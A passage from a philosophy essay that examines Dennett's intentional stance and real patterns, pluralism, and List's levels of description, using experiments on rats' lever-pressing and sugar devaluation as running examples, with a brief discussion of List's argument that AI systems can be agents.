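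Someone who knew the rule could predict the grid perfectly, but only by calculating trillions of cells at every step. It would be much quicker to recognise the chess player and predict its next move by asking which move was best, though also riskier, since the program might play badly or stray cells might break it. Dennett thinks that we accept some risk of error for speed in much the same way when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at them.

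Fodor would expect an orderly pattern in behaviour to come from an equally orderly structure in the brain. Dennett uses another set of frames to show that it may not. He scattered black dots around five central positions, which gave bars with blurred edges. A program then repeatedly chose three dots in a column and gave all three the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although no step specified where their edges were. So a rat could behave as a sentence-like belief would make it behave, even if nothing in its brain had the structure of a sentence.

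A serious objection to equating belief with a pattern is that two incompatible interpretations might predict an agent equally well. Dennett discusses an imaginary woman called Ella, to whom two observers, Brown and Jones, attribute slightly different beliefs and desires. Over the years both predict her behaviour well, with some errors. On one occasion Brown's interpretation implies that she will kill herself and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Jones can count it as one more error, as Brown does when he wrongly predicts whether she will order steak or lobster.

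Davidson compared such differences to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett rejects the comparison because the two scales never lead to different predictions. He accepts that there may be two real patterns in Ella's behaviour and no further fact about which beliefs she really has. He adds that the evidence can still rule out many interpretations. An observer who has to explain away each failure with another strange belief, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates, is wrong.

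This reply shows that both interpretations can be useful, but it is less convincing as an account of what Ella intended. Dennett grants that close study of the moments before her death would favour Brown, but says this would require leaving the intentional stance for a more detailed kind of description, which neither observer was using. Someone who wants quick predictions can reasonably ignore those details, but someone who wants to know what Ella intended has no reason to.

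The problem is smaller for rats, because an experimenter can repeat the situation in which two interpretations disagree. If one interpretation reliably predicts their behaviour better, it describes the pattern more accurately, even by Dennett's standard. Dennett needs a case in which neither observer can learn from the other's successes, and such cases may be rare when we can run the same test on forty similar animals.

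*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion, on which a physical system really shows a pattern only if a short computer program can interpret the system as showing it. This would help with Putnam's rock, since the only way to match a rock's states to those of an arbitrary machine is to list them one by one. It might not exclude the mechanical rat, because a short program could translate each place in that rat's table into a planning rat's belief and desire.

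On Dennett's account, the planning rat and the mechanical rat both have beliefs and desires, because both show the same pattern. The habitual rat's refusal to eat sugar fits a rational creature that dislikes sugar, but its pressing after devaluation doesn't. If most of its behaviour fits the pattern, an interpreter can still say that it has beliefs and desires and treat the pressing as noise. A good description of its habit would then show that the pressing follows a second pattern.

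### Pluralism: different questions or different subjects

Pluralists think that several descriptions of an animal can be true without one replacing the others. Their case has three parts:

1. Different questions about an animal need different concepts. We can't explain why the control rats pressed more by listing the positions of their molecules, or how a synapse strengthens by mentioning sugar.
2. An answer in one set of concepts can give information that an answer in another set leaves out.
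3. So accounts of the rat's responses, its mechanism and its beliefs can all be true and useful, and we needn't choose one as the real explanation.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's idea of a "program explanation", which Bosse and colleagues discuss, supports the second premise. When we say that a vase broke because it was fragile, we imply that it had some structure that would make it break and that other fragile vases would have broken too, even though we don't name the molecular bonds that gave way. Likewise, a rat's desire for sugar ensures that some neural state will lead it to press, and we can infer that other rats with the same desire and belief would press too.

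In one version of pluralism, the descriptions have different subjects. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett distinguished the personal level, which concerns the whole person, from the subpersonal level, which concerns parts of the brain and body. For example, a person pulls their hand off a hot stove because it hurts. If we ask how they know where it hurts, we can say little more about the person than that they just know. We can describe their nerves and brain processes, but then we are no longer describing the person, because nerves don't feel pain. Similarly, it is the whole rat that wants sugar, not its amygdala.

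The distinction prevents a confusion, but it doesn't make the two levels independent. If they were independent, damage to the rear dorsomedial striatum couldn't be evidence about whether a rat presses a lever because it wants sugar. A defender of the distinction can say that the rat, not its striatum, wants the sugar, and that the striatum makes this wanting possible. We would still need to know how the striatum makes it possible.

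Christian List, who developed the reply to Kim with Menzies, holds that the descriptions have the same subject but use different concepts. In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, List (2022) represents a level of description as a way of sorting possible states of the world into groups, where states in the same group count as the same at that level. Suppose two rats both expect a pellet from half their presses, but one values a pellet at 1 and the other at 0.9. They fall into different groups under a description of their mechanisms, but into the same group under a description that mentions only whether each rat wants pellets.

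One level is higher than another if it includes only some of the other's distinctions. Levels can't always be ranked in a single order. List thinks biology and geology may both be higher than physics without either being higher than the other. The rat's policy and beliefs are related in a similar way. Two rats can both want sugar but have different policies, for example if one presses 82% of the time and the other 79%. And if Carruthers is right that belief requires a certain architecture, a planning rat and the mechanical rat have the same policy but different beliefs. So neither policy nor belief is a coarser version of the other, although a complete description of the mechanism determines both.

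Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz explain in *Extending List's Levels* that List's *Levels* (2016) orders levels by supervenience. Reduction also requires a translation that gives each higher-level sentence an equivalent lower-level sentence and preserves relations such as negation and consistency. Supervenience doesn't guarantee such a translation. We can number all the finite sentences of a language, but if there are infinitely many possible states, there are too many ways of grouping them to number. So a higher-level word could pick out a group of states that no lower-level sentence describes. In the simple model of the planning rat, however, the translation is easy, because "wants sugar" means that the stored worth of sugar is above zero.

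Whether the future is open can depend on the level of description. Suppose that 100 equally likely neural states all count as wanting sugar, and that 82 of them lead to a press. Each neural state settles what the rat will do, but wanting sugar leaves open whether it will press. List (2025) uses this point in *Can AI systems have free will?* to argue that a computer running a deterministic program could still have alternatives to choose from.

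The paper applies levels of description to AI systems more generally. Engineers can describe a computer as electricity flowing through chips, as a series of binary operations or as a running application, and all three can be correct. List argues that some AI systems also need a description as agents with beliefs and goals, and that knowing the algorithm doesn't make that description false. He treats successful prediction from the intentional stance as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett treats it as what agency is. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

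List wouldn't describe a thermostat or a simple chess computer as making choices, because a mechanical description explains them equally well and he requires the intentional description to be clearly better. This could count against the planning rat, since a formula with two stored numbers also explains its pressing. As physiologists came to understand the rat better, the case for its desires would weaken, even though the rat hadn't changed. But List mentions a possible reply for the chess computer, that a description hasn't really eliminated choice if it still refers to what the system is trying to maximise. The same reply would apply to the rat, because its formula still multiplies the chance of a pellet by what a pellet is worth to the rat.

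Pluralism allows all three descriptions of the planning rat to be true, but it doesn't make every description of the habitual rat true. "It presses because it now wants sugar" is false, and we can't defend it as true at the level of beliefs and desires, because the devaluation test tested it at that level. Beliefs and desires can still explain other things about the habitual rat, such as why it leaves the pellets in the tray and why it learned to press.

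The hardest question for pluralists is why the descriptions agree so well. Whenever illness lowers the value a planning rat stores for sugar, the rat also stops wanting sugar. If the two descriptions only answered different questions, this would be a remarkable coincidence. A pluralist can reply that the desire supervenes on the mechanism, so the desire can't change unless the mechanism does. But Kim objected that supervenience is only the claim that the levels vary together and doesn't explain why they do. Boogerd and colleagues make a similar complaint when they call supervenience and multiple realisability blunt instruments for studying particular cases.

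A better reply is to look for the connection in each case. Boogerd and colleagues recommend treating links between levels as hypotheses that scientists revise as both theories develop. For the planning rat, the link is that a stored number does what we expect a desire for sugar to do, so changing the number changes the desire. This is the reductionist's explanation, restricted to animals with the rat's makeup. Bosse and colleagues argue that a reduction doesn't have to replace the theory it reduces, so a pluralist can accept this explanation and still use the language of belief and desire. But a pluralist who rejects every such link cannot explain why an injection of lithium chloride changes what a rat wants.
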